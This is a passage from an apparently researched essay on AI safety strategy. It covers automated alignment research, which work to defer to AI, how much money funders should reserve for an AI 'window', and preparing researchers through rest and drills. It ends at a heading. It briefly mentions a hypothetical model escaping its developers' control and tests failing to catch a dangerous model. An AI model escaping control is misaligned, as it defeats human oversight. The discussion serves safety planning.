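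For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures, and each had up to eight hours. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the AI because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Another part of the study is more relevant to the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

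Human knowledge still mattered, since both groups read the same literature and worked towards benchmarks people had chosen. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the AI closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, although they tried this only once. And 98% of the AI's methods against sycophancy followed an approach people had published in 2023. Earlier written research therefore shaped the results, but extra guidance from experienced researchers made no visible difference.

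The study's main limit is clearer from its other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The results may not carry over to open-ended research that nobody can score automatically.

An earlier experiment shows that even a high score may not hold up in practice. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The setup stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability in seven days. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the result in production.

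In less tightly defined projects, people mostly helped by getting the AI unstuck. During *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for finding out what happens inside a model, people gave an AI agent 22 inputs in 25.5 hours. None pointed it towards any of its nine breakthroughs. The most useful input was a suggestion to try radical approaches, which got the agent to stop making small adjustments, though it came up with the new approach itself. When people encouraged it to test an idea it had set aside, the idea didn't help, as the agent had expected.

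A test in *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a system that writes research papers, points the same way. A run without human help and a run that a person steered both scored 7.0, while another unaided run, which stalled before producing results, scored 3.0. The runs covered different topics, so the comparison is loose.

People also seem to contribute by judging whether research matters and what it shows. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The agents overcame every technical obstacle but one. But a human expert couldn't see why one project's subject mattered, and an expert criticized the other project for generalizing from limited experiments.

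*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) found similar weaknesses in a study on searching telecom support tickets. The agents tended to refine details instead of reconsidering the overall design, and they often needed "babysitting". They also started from data, code and tests that people had prepared. More recent agents may not have these weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 coding sessions, gives the multiplicative model its clearest support. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But experts may bring tasks that are easier to specify, and more work per instruction doesn't necessarily mean better research.

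A proper test of the model would give the same AI and the same open-ended problem to supervisors with different levels of understanding, and none of these studies did that. Together, they suggest that *k* is close to 0 for choosing methods when a reliable score exists, and higher for deciding what to measure and whether the result means anything.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Making a model more capable involves mostly crisp tasks, because researchers can train it and measure the improvement. Alignment research involves a lot of fuzzy tasks, because nobody can safely test whether a very powerful model is aligned by deploying it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much these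 reveal.

They also have to combine the evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests are independent, but 10% if they all share the same flaw. AIs that come from the same training are especially likely to produce tests with a common flaw, so a person who spots it could be worth more than thousands of further experiments.

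However, Bowkis and colleagues also think that human judgement on many of these tasks is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. More years of study would help a supervisor only if they improved the supervisor's judgement, and people in some fields have worked for a long time without finding out whether further study improved theirs.

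### Leaving work for AI to do later

Ord has since responded to a proposal that AI strategy researchers put off questions that later AI could answer. He agrees that this is an important consideration but thinks it should rarely be decisive, because nobody knows which questions AI will answer in time.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that, before anyone needs the answer to a question, AI will do over 100 times as much work on it as people could do now, and a 50% chance that AI will add nothing. Today's work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value roughly halves. If the chance that AI does the work is 90%, the expected value falls about tenfold.

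A 50% chance that AI help will later overwhelm the work done now on a topic isn't enough to rule that topic out, because the best project in one area is often more than twice as good as the best in another. For a whole field, Ord assumes logarithmic returns and calculates that a topic with a 50% chance should get half as much work as an equally important one that AI won't reach. At 90%, it should get a tenth as much. Ord treats AI help as either overwhelming or absent, and isn't sure how much that simplification matters.

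He thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do the work in time. Outside researchers may not have access to the best AI. The answer may have to come early, because people need time to get used to an idea before they act on it. Or AI may become very good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. A researcher who works on such a question anyway can design the project for a future in which AI help doesn't come in time, since that is when the project will matter most.

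Unfinished research may still be useful if AI can continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, April 2025) argues that people should keep working on problems that would take them decades to solve. If the only well-developed lines of research are those with quick applications, AI may neglect the others. A half-finished theory gives people something specific to ask AI to work on.

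Jurkovic replied that the work would be wasted if AI companies' leaders didn't take it seriously, because the companies' AI would never pursue it. Researchers should therefore make their ideas credible and explain clearly how those ideas would help. Another reader thought the leaders would matter little, since outsiders can themselves use models nearly as good as the best. That was reasonably accurate in 2025, but it wouldn't be if a company kept its best models or most of its computing power for its own research.

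The commenter Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Researchers who expect only months or a few years could instead work on monitoring today's models or on policy, and a mistaken theory might lead AI in the wrong direction. The tenfold guess is similar to Ord's figure from 2014 and his calculation for a 90% chance, but all three are guesses or illustrations, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

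### Sorting work into now and later

These arguments suggest a rule for sorting work, based on three properties:

- Lead time: count only the part that AI can't shorten. If the work wouldn't be ready in time after a start on the day the window opens, start now.
- Use of AI labour: if people need the work before they can use AI safely or give it something useful to do, finish it before the window opens.
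- Ease of automation: for everything else, estimate the chance that AI will do the work in time and reduce its value accordingly, as Ord does.

A reader who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel's essay has similar priorities. Before crunch time, they would work on oversight, on problems that AI won't speed up much (such as policy and very conceptual research), and on problems that a few years of effort could make easier for AI to work on.

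| Work | Lead time AI can't shorten | Ease of automation | Makes AI labour usable? | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Long | Low without capable robots | No | Now |
| Training researchers | Months to years | Partial | Yes, if they learn to judge AI research | Now, if they will be ready in time |
| Passing a law | Often 6 months or more | High for drafting, low for winning support | Seldom | Now |
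| Conceptual alignment research | Uncertain | Low so far | Yes, if it gives AI a clear problem | Now, at least until AI can take over |
| Routine machine-learning experiments | Short | High | Seldom | Leave to AI |

Protective equipment is the clearest case for starting now. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that planners should often specialize in what AI will find hardest later, and gave stockpiles of equipment and vaccines as a prime example. AI that could help someone create a dangerous virus might arrive before AI that is much use for building factories and warehouses. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs an excellent defence against biological weapons but can't help manufacture the 10 billion units it recommends. Stockpiling protective equipment also requires little foresight, because good masks protect against many airborne diseases.

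Whether to train a researcher now depends on when the person will be ready and what they learn. Someone who could be ready in six months might be able to work during most of a window that opens in late 2027, while someone who needs five years is mainly preparing for a window that opens later. The evidence from 2026 weakens the case for training people to devise methods for well-defined problems. The case is stronger for teaching them to design tests, notice when different pieces of evidence share a flaw, and recognize convincing but wrong arguments. Jurkovic adds that companies may at some point want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and that people without recognized credentials or good relations with the companies are less likely to get those jobs.

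Work on a law needs to start early because a legislature won't move 100 times faster when AI does. Jurkovic estimates that a law or executive order in California would take 6 to 12 months, which is at least half of a 12-month window. AI can already help with drafting and legal research, so people should spend their time finding sponsors and building support. If Stein-Perlman is right that new political opportunities may appear near the end, groups that have a bill and a coalition ready will be able to use them. A law written now may set the wrong rules for later systems, which is a reason to favour measures that would be useful in many situations, such as requiring companies to report how fast their research is going.

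Conceptual alignment research, such as finding a precise definition of what it means for an AI to be honest about what it knows, is the hardest case. Cotra expects AI to be better at tasks where success shows quickly, and this research gives little quick feedback, so it is a poor candidate for leaving to AI. But it may also take people longer than they have, and nearsightedness still applies, since a theory may not fit the systems that companies build.

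The best reason to do this work now is that it could turn a vague problem into one that AI can work on. The reply to Gietelink Oldenziel cites the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as research that a few years of effort might bring to that point. Researchers who expect less time can aim for a smaller result, such as a clear statement of the problem, a list of failed approaches, and a way to recognize a correct solution. Chen and colleagues' AI drew heavily on published work, which suggests that clear written results could be useful even if the people who wrote them never supervise an AI.

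Routine experiments, such as trying many variations of a training method, are the best work to leave to AI. Jurkovic advised researchers in 2025 to delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering became cheap. For well-defined problems, it largely has. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each AI researcher cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training. At that rate, five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost about $960, as much as 6.4 hours of a human researcher's time.

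So a researcher who wants to run experiments of this kind may no longer need to wait for crunch time. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research as a whole, including the ideas. It recommends automating many such processes in safety work now, while preparing for AI that can do the rest. People should still design a few experiments themselves, especially ones that could show that a whole line of research is a mistake, and should build the benchmarks for AI to improve on.

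## Deciding how much money to hold back

If AI can run experiments for a few dollars an hour, a funder has a reason to save money until AI can do the research that matters most. The funder could instead pay people now to found organizations, win officials' trust and learn to judge AI's work. Nobody can buy these things at short notice. A reserve helps only if the funder notices the window in time and someone is still willing to sell what the funder needs.

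### How the 2022 model works

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how much money a single funder should hold back. The funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws.

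Let *M*, *R* and *I* be the stocks of money, research and influence, *x* the yearly spending on research and *y* the yearly spending on influence. With Cook's default values, the stocks change as follows:

- Money: d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*
- Research: d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- Influence: d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year and gradually falls to 8.5%. Exponents below 1 mean diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget adds to the stock only 23% faster. Research slowly goes out of date. Influence halves in 2.8 years if the funder stops paying for it, because the companies it influences lose ground to others. The factor *c* falls over time as more groups compete to influence AI developers.

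Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3). A large stock of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *l* sets how steep the curve is, and *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. In the model's medium case, the chance would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022. Successive increases of 10 units in preparedness would raise it to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86%, so the same effort raises the chance most in the middle of the curve.

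Nobody knows the arrival date, so the funder multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability *p* that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

The last factor is a 2% annual discount for the risk of other disasters that would make the work irrelevant. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest *U*. Money left over when AGI arrives adds nothing to *U*.

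The published equations contain two misprints. One version omits the "1 /" from *Q*, which would make the probability greater than 1. The influence equation subtracts a negative constant, which would make influence grow by itself, although the text says it decays.

### What the model recommended

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 and, in brackets, how much higher *U* is than with a constant 4% a year. The bottom row has ranges because the text gives different figures in different places.

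| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

A high recommended spending rate doesn't always bring a large gain. When AGI is near and safety is hard, the funder should spend faster than in any other scenario, but gains only 12% by doing so. When safety is hard but AGI is far off, the spending schedule hardly matters.

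The recommended spending rates also fell when Cook stopped treating the inputs as known. Cook drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges and looked for a spending schedule that did well across the samples. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples, but these lower rates suggest that much of the case for spending 20 or 30% a year depends on confidence in particular inputs.

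Those inputs, about 40 in all, are rough. Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of the effective altruism community's money included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the model came out. Without his money, the community's total drops from about $32 billion to $15 billion, and its annual growth since 2015 drops from 21% to roughly 6 or 7%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though in the cases Cook and Corlouer tried, that rate stayed above what funders were spending.

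The recommended spending rate also depends on the value of leftover money. In an earlier, simpler model, which assumed that money would still be useful after AGI arrived safely, the rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with a median arrival date only ten years away. In a draft that gave leftover money no value, the recommended rates were much higher and sometimes reached 100%.

### The effect of an alarm

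The results in the table assume no warning. Cook and Corlouer also modeled a funder who learns from an alarm exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder then spent 10% of the money over six months, *U* was 36% higher than with no alarm. If the alarm came a year ahead and the funder spent 20%, *U* was 56% higher. The yearly rate of spending is the same, so the larger gain comes from having twice as long to spend.

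The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, so a funder who will get a warning does best to save less beforehand. Cook and Corlouer suspect the S-shaped curve is responsible, as it is when they give the funder more money to begin with. In the medium case, suppose the funder could add 10 units of preparedness before the alarm and 10 after it. The early units alone would raise the chance of success from 10% to 23%, a gain of 13 points. If the late units are coming anyway, the early ones raise it from 23% to 45%, a gain of 22 points.

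The default values give two more reasons to spend before the alarm. Doubling the research done before the alarm makes research during it 23% faster. The funder can also spend only a tenth or a fifth of the remaining money before AGI arrives, so most of what it saved is wasted.

The alarm results give little support for a large reserve. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy very little research at the end, because only a few people inside the leading company could do anything useful. They therefore lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05, so ten times as much money speeds up research by only 12%. Someone who expects to buy AI labour in bulk would choose a much higher exponent, and Cook and Corlouer suggest raising the returns in that case.

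The economist Phil Trammell found a more basic problem. The value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit used to measure money. Research spending of $100 million is 100 when counted in millions, so it adds 100^0.3 ≈ 4.0 units a year before the alarm and 100^0.05 ≈ 1.3 after it. Counted in billions, the same spending is 0.1, so it adds 0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.5 units a year before the alarm and 0.1^0.05 ≈ 0.9 after it. Spending early therefore looks about three times as good as spending late when money is counted in millions, but little more than half as good when it is counted in billions.

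Cook replied that the main results involve no alarm and that counting in millions at least keeps the effect in the intended direction. A later version could fix the error by using the same exponent before and after the alarm, with a multiplier for the difference. The error still affects the 36% and 56% figures, since both depend on spending after an alarm. They illustrate how a warning could help, but they aren't reliable enough to use for setting a budget.

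Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider what other donors will do and how they might respond, which makes this a game theory problem that is much harder to solve. Cook thought a single funder was a good enough approximation because the community shares a goal. That was more reasonable in 2022 than it is today, when several very large donors are about to appear.

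### Building capacity or "crunching"

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is less about money and applies more easily to a team or a person. It has one stock of capacity that grows, such as skills, trust and staff, and another of direct work that soon goes out of date, such as safety measures for current systems or favours asked of politicians. Each year the planner decides how much capacity to use up on direct work, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. They use "crunch time" for any period of heavy crunching, so the planner chooses when it happens.

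Capacity *K* follows d*K*/d*t* = *rK* − *x*, where *x* is the capacity used for crunching each year and the growth rate *r* falls from 40% a year towards 20%. Direct work *C* follows d*C*/d*t* = *c* × *x*^0.3 − 0.5*C*, so only 37% of it is still useful after two years. The planner should use 5–10% of capacity a year for crunching if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

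In every case, crunching peaks after the single most likely arrival date, because waiting another year is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving falls. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Copying these rates today would be unwise, because the model's arrival dates follow a curve that gives almost no probability to the first few years. In November 2026, several forecasters put a large part of their probability on the next few years, and Cook and Corlouer say that more weight on the early years would mean more crunching at the start.

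### Saving billions for AI labour

In 2025 Cotra told 80,000 Hours how a foundation could hold back billions of dollars and spend them very quickly on AI labour once the window opened. Open Philanthropy was then spending more than 80% of its grant money on salaries. Cotra thought that in a few years it might be better to spend most of it on access to AI models or on renting the chips that run them. To prepare, a foundation could track its AI spending separately and check whether that share of the budget is rising as fast as AI improves.

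Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, 2026) goes further, arguing that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Donors who expect transformative AI could earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing in it, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. AI could then replace the staff whom charities struggle to hire. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find great bargains, such as paying for research in fields that few people work on now.

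They don't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending, a major difference from the 2022 model, in which unspent money becomes worthless on that day. Their advice also fits MacAskill's concern with how good the future will be if people avoid a takeover, since money for improving that future could remain useful for longer than money for preventing a takeover.

Forethought also lists reasons for doubt. A donor's values may change over years of saving, though the donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. New donors may crowd out the saved money. MacAskill worries that people may learn to give on a large scale only by trying things one after another in the real world, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors, who don't exhaust today's best opportunities.

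### Whether outsiders can buy it

A foundation that holds money back may find that AI labour has become too expensive, or that nobody will sell it the best of that labour. Cotra expects computing prices to rise if companies would rather use their chips to train better models than to serve customers. The foundation can hedge by owning assets that rise in value when computing gets more expensive. It could buy chips, rent them out in normal times and use them itself during the window. It could instead hold shares in Nvidia and other companies that profit from AI.

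Suppose a $1 billion reserve could buy a certain amount of AI labour today. In the table, the hedge exactly follows the price of computing, which is a generous assumption.

| Share of the reserve in the hedge | If the price rises fivefold | If the price falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buys 20% as much | Buys 5 times as much |
| Half | Buys 60% as much | Buys 3 times as much |
| All | Buys the same amount | Buys the same amount |

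In practice the match would be looser. Nvidia's share price depends on competition and investors' mood as well as on demand for chips. A foundation that invested its whole reserve in the AI industry would also lose heavily in a crash, perhaps at the same time as its grantees' other donors.

A foundation that owns chips would still need the latest models to run on them, and Cotra says it might have to make deals with AI companies for access. She guesses that the market will be fairly open at the start of the window, but this doesn't guarantee access later. Investors who want profits can force the leading company to keep selling its best models, but only while rivals are close behind. The foundation could therefore count on access least when one company is far ahead, which may be the situation it fears most.

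Even a foundation with full access to AI labour could usefully spend only so much money during the window, because some work depends on steps that have to happen in sequence. Deep theoretical work and talks between the United States and China, for instance, would not speed up in proportion to the AI labour the foundation bought.

### The case for spending now

Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, replied to MacAskill in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends giving away 30–50% by then. Spread evenly from August 2026, Manifund's figure is about 9–15% a year, which is within Cook and Corlouer's range, while MacAskill's is about 1.5% a year, which is well below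 it.

Manifund's main argument is that other donors' money will grow as well, since most of them already own shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor would provide only 1% of the total.

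The figure of $100 billion a year looks far too high, because one 2026 estimate puts the total stock of money for AI safety at about $100 billion and another puts it at $40 billion. If new donors spread $100 billion over five years, they would give $20 billion a year, or $200 billion a year after tenfold growth. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 5% of the total. If impact depends on a donor's share, waiting is better only if a year's philanthropy in the window is more than about ten times as important as this year's. Cheaper AI labour doesn't change this by itself, because it makes every donor's money go further.

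Smaller donors have made similar calculations. Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, estimated in late 2025 that a $100,000 gift would add 9% to funding that year but only 1% the next. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* describes a couple who had given away half their income since 2014 and drew on savings to give 81% in 2025, partly to help build organizations that could use the coming money well. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* is by someone who once suggested saving to give later but changed their mind because they expect new money to use up many of the best opportunities soon.

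These arguments depend on the new money arriving. Kaufman notes that Anthropic could fail, or its employees might be unable to sell their shares for a long time or might want to fund other things. In a discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one participant recalled expecting far more donors after a well-known public statement on AI risk, but most never appeared. Another thought the loss of FTX had hidden real growth and offered to bet that there would be much more money within two years.

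Manifund also argues that organizations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn to give by giving. MacAskill partly agrees. He would still fund the good opportunities that exist now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks spending that makes later giving more effective is often the best use of money. Manifund replies that much of ordinary giving already does this, since a grant to a new charity also gives larger donors something to fund later. They therefore disagree less about what to fund than about how much money such work can absorb.

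Some opportunities to give expire. In August, Manifund pointed to the 2026 US elections, where it expected about $20 billion of spending. Those elections are now over. US law also limits what one person can give directly to a candidate to about $7,000 for a whole campaign, so a donor who gave nothing in 2026 can't give double in 2028.

Mowshowitz objects, in the passage quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, that saved money will matter little because people will either have lost already or be winning. If they are winning, he argues, funding will be plentiful and the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. He adds that investing in AI may speed up what the donor is worried about. His first point leaves out the case Cotra's reserve is meant for, in which the outcome is still open and AI labour is scarce. The likelihood of that case matters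 more than the return on the investments.

### More money than people to spend it

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without setting a date, and it also funds life sciences and community programmes. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff and founders couldn't freely sell their shares and expected to wait until about six months after a stock market listing.

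One analysis estimated that there was about 30 times more money than AI safety nonprofits could spend. These nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year at the time, and the analysis estimated that doubling that amount would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar. If so, a large donor may end up with a reserve without having planned one.

People who can find and check projects are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants for its main donor in 2026. It estimated that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When it fails to fill a post, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Critics asked why it didn't give more to well-known groups, several of which could use another $10 million. It replied, among other things, that some of these groups want other donors, some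 extra projects fall below its standard, and others still need someone to examine them.

At those rates, spending $10 billion in a 12-month window would take 100 to 330 grantmakers. Cotra put Coefficient Giving's whole AI team at 45 people in late 2025. Making a few huge purchases of AI labour would take fewer people, but someone would still have to decide what the AI should work on and judge whether the results were good.

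Grantmaking can speed up in an emergency. After FTX collapsed, hundreds of people lost grants they had been promised, and Cotra made about 50 replacement grants in six weeks, though she had never made a grant before. She couldn't look deeply into any of them. The episode suggests another use for a reserve: keeping good organizations running when another donor fails. This use doesn't depend on AI labour or on predicting when the window will open.

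Money can also pile up through habit. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), even wealthy people tend to give only about 1 or 1.5% a year. That is about the same rate as in MacAskill's plan, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful saver from someone who hasn't got round to giving. Wealth advisers encourage Anthropic's newly rich employees to use donor-advised funds, which provide the tax benefit immediately and let the money sit for as long as the donor likes.

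### Questions to answer before setting a reserve

An extra dollar belongs in the reserve if *q* × *g* × *v* is greater than 1. Here *q* is the chance that the funder will manage to spend it usefully in the window, *g* is how many times over it will have grown, and *v* is the value of a dollar spent then compared with one spent today. With *q* at 30% and fivefold growth, saving is better if *v* is above 0.67. With no growth, *v* must be above 3.3. If *q* is only 10%, even fivefold growth requires *v* to be above 2. To estimate these numbers, a funder needs answers to several practical questions:

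- How much could we spend in the time available? If the window lasts 12 months and the signal and approvals use up six, spending at Coefficient Giving's 2026 rate would use about $500 million. A larger reserve needs a faster way to spend or another purpose.
- What exactly would we buy, and from whom? A funder with no agreement for access should assume a lower *q*, and should know what it would buy if the leading company refused.
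- What will other donors do? If their money will grow as fast as ours and go to the same projects, *v* should be low. A reserve for something they can't or won't fund is easier to justify.
- Which projects have to start now? Those with long lead times should get their money before the funder sets the reserve, especially if they would make later spending more useful. Forethought's earlier advice that funders should aim at later dates is partly about having time to build such organizations.
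- What will release the money? The funder should choose the evidence in advance, allow for false alarms, and name the people who can act on it.
- When will we stop waiting? Without a date for reviewing the decision, a reserve for crunch time can turn into a permanent endowment.

A funder could divide its money, paying for people and institutions now, keeping a modest sum that it can spend within weeks, and investing the rest for a longer or later window. It needn't revise this division every month as forecasts change. When Cook later extended the model, shifting less than 10 percentage points of probability between a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039 made almost no difference to how well the best schedule did.

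## Preparing people and organizations

Money held back for the window is useful only if people are ready to act when it opens. Tyre (2021) gives an early list of ways to get ready in *How do we prepare for final crunch time*. He takes seriously the idea that most alignment research will happen in the last few years. If so, the main job of people working earlier would be to equip those who do that research. He calls the list a brainstorm and offers no test of its suggestions.

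### What individuals can practise

Tyre wants researchers to learn the fields they will need before the window opens, because studying during it would take time from research. The obvious fields are machine learning, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the mathematics of probability and causation. Tyre also suggests neuroscience, computer security and geopolitics, the last in case the best technical approach depends on the balance of power between states. In a reply, Kokotajlo added public speaking and debate. AI can now explain most of these subjects on request, which weakens the case for memorizing them, but people still need to know enough to notice when a convincing answer is wrong.

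Tyre would also spend a week or a month each year getting as much research done as possible, whatever it cost. For example, a researcher might pay someone to stay nearby all day and listen whenever they needed to talk through a problem. Paying a full salary for that makes little sense in an ordinary year but might during the window, and a researcher who has never tried it won't know whether it helps. Some of these experiments may be worth continuing in normal times.

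People who think everything depends on them will be tempted to skip rest, or to take only as much as they need to keep functioning. Tyre points out that neither approach maximizes output. As an invented example, suppose *h* hours of work a week produce *h* × (1 − *h*/100) units of research. Output peaks at 50 hours, which produce 25 units. Someone who works 70 hours produces 21 units, fewer than the 24 they would produce in 40.

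Tyre proposes finding the best amount of rest by binary search, repeatedly testing whether more or less rest works better and halving the range. But research output varies a lot from week to week. If it typically varies by 30% around its average, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two schedules requires about 140 weeks on each, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a 30% difference requires about 16. People can therefore find out in advance that they are badly overworked, but hardly anyone can find their exact optimum.

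Tyre expected powerful new AI tools to appear at least monthly during the window, and worried that researchers would use only the features that resembled their old tools. Teams could practise by competing to make the best use of an unfamiliar tool, or could pay someone to turn new AI developments into working methods and teach those methods to everyone else. This is easy to practise today because the tools already change quickly. Teams should measure the results, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

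Tyre was least sure how to teach people to stay steady. People who feel responsible for the whole future might deceive themselves about the danger, become frantic or sink into depression. Tyre wondered whether meditation would help. Kokotajlo thought there might be lessons in how military medics and officers are trained, but suspected that armies may mostly select calm people rather than train people to be calm. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky attributes his own steadiness to a distaste for drama and to remembering that "it's not about me", and doubts that his answer will help anyone else.

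Another reader of Tyre's essay guessed that many groups of two to four people could achieve far more together once they trusted each other and knew how to settle misunderstandings. That kind of trust takes time, so they would need to build it before the window opens.

### Emergencies of hours, months and years

How much of ordinary life to give up in an emergency depends on whether it lasts for hours, months or years. This is the first principle in Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022).

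If a model escapes its developers' control one night, the people who respond can go without sleep until morning. A 12-month window is too long for that, so a team needs days off and deputies who can take over. In the years before the window, people depend on their health, savings and friendships. In all three cases, it helps if colleagues stay calm, admit mistakes quickly, know whom to call and trust each other. This advice is based on common sense rather than tests.

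COVID-19 was an emergency on all three time scales. Hospitals had to make decisions within hours, and vaccine developers worked for months. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 and didn't end it until May 2023, so anyone who put ordinary life on hold until it was over waited more than three years.

One of Tyre's readers drew a different lesson from the pandemic. BioNTech had been working on cancer before it developed a COVID vaccine, and people from neighbouring fields might likewise join alignment research late. Another reader suggested keeping a network of people who would switch to alignment once someone declared crunch time. Organizers would have to prepare for this in advance, because newcomers need tasks, computer access and someone to supervise them.

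Suppose someone can produce 20% more than usual for six months by giving up rest and friends, but then works at 40% of their usual rate for three months while they recover. After six months they are 1.2 months of normal work ahead. They lose 0.6 months of that lead in each month of recovery, so it is gone eight months after they started, and after nine they are behind. Working this way helps only if the window closes within eight months. Someone who started in early 2025, when the forum essay said crunch time was probably near, would have fallen behind about a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

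Some people have made such sacrifices. Salamon wrote the essay after various people said they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In an online discussion about preparing for advanced AI, one reader described sleeping less, planning a well-stocked rural estate and no longer paying into a retirement account. Skipping payments of $10,000 a year for five years would leave someone with about $187,000 less after 30 years, assuming a 5% annual return. These accounts don't show how common such choices are, or how many people have burned out or abandoned their training because they thought the end was near.

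### Drills

In a reply to Tyre, Kokotajlo described two kinds of drill. In a "fire drill", a team spends a day or a week acting as if something dramatic has just happened. In Kokotajlo's example, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week. Two journalists want interviews, and the team has to prepare for an emergency meeting of the AI safety community that evening. In a "snap drill", a team sees how much of its goals for the next two months it can achieve in a week.

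Kokotajlo had discussed the fire drill with colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, but the group never got round to trying one. His favourite idea, which needed even less organization, was that people should regularly imagine news that a rapid takeoff is near and think through what they would do. He expected this to help even if none of the imagined events happened.

A drill teaches more if it includes some real work. A foundation could pretend on a Monday that the window has opened and try to buy $100,000 of AI labour for a grantee by Friday. It might discover that its lawyers need three weeks to check the contract, or that the grantee has nobody who can supervise the work. The foundation could fix those problems and repeat the drill six months later with a different scenario to see whether it had become faster. However, a team that finishes two months' work in a week during a snap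 drill may have skipped checks.

### Tabletop exercises

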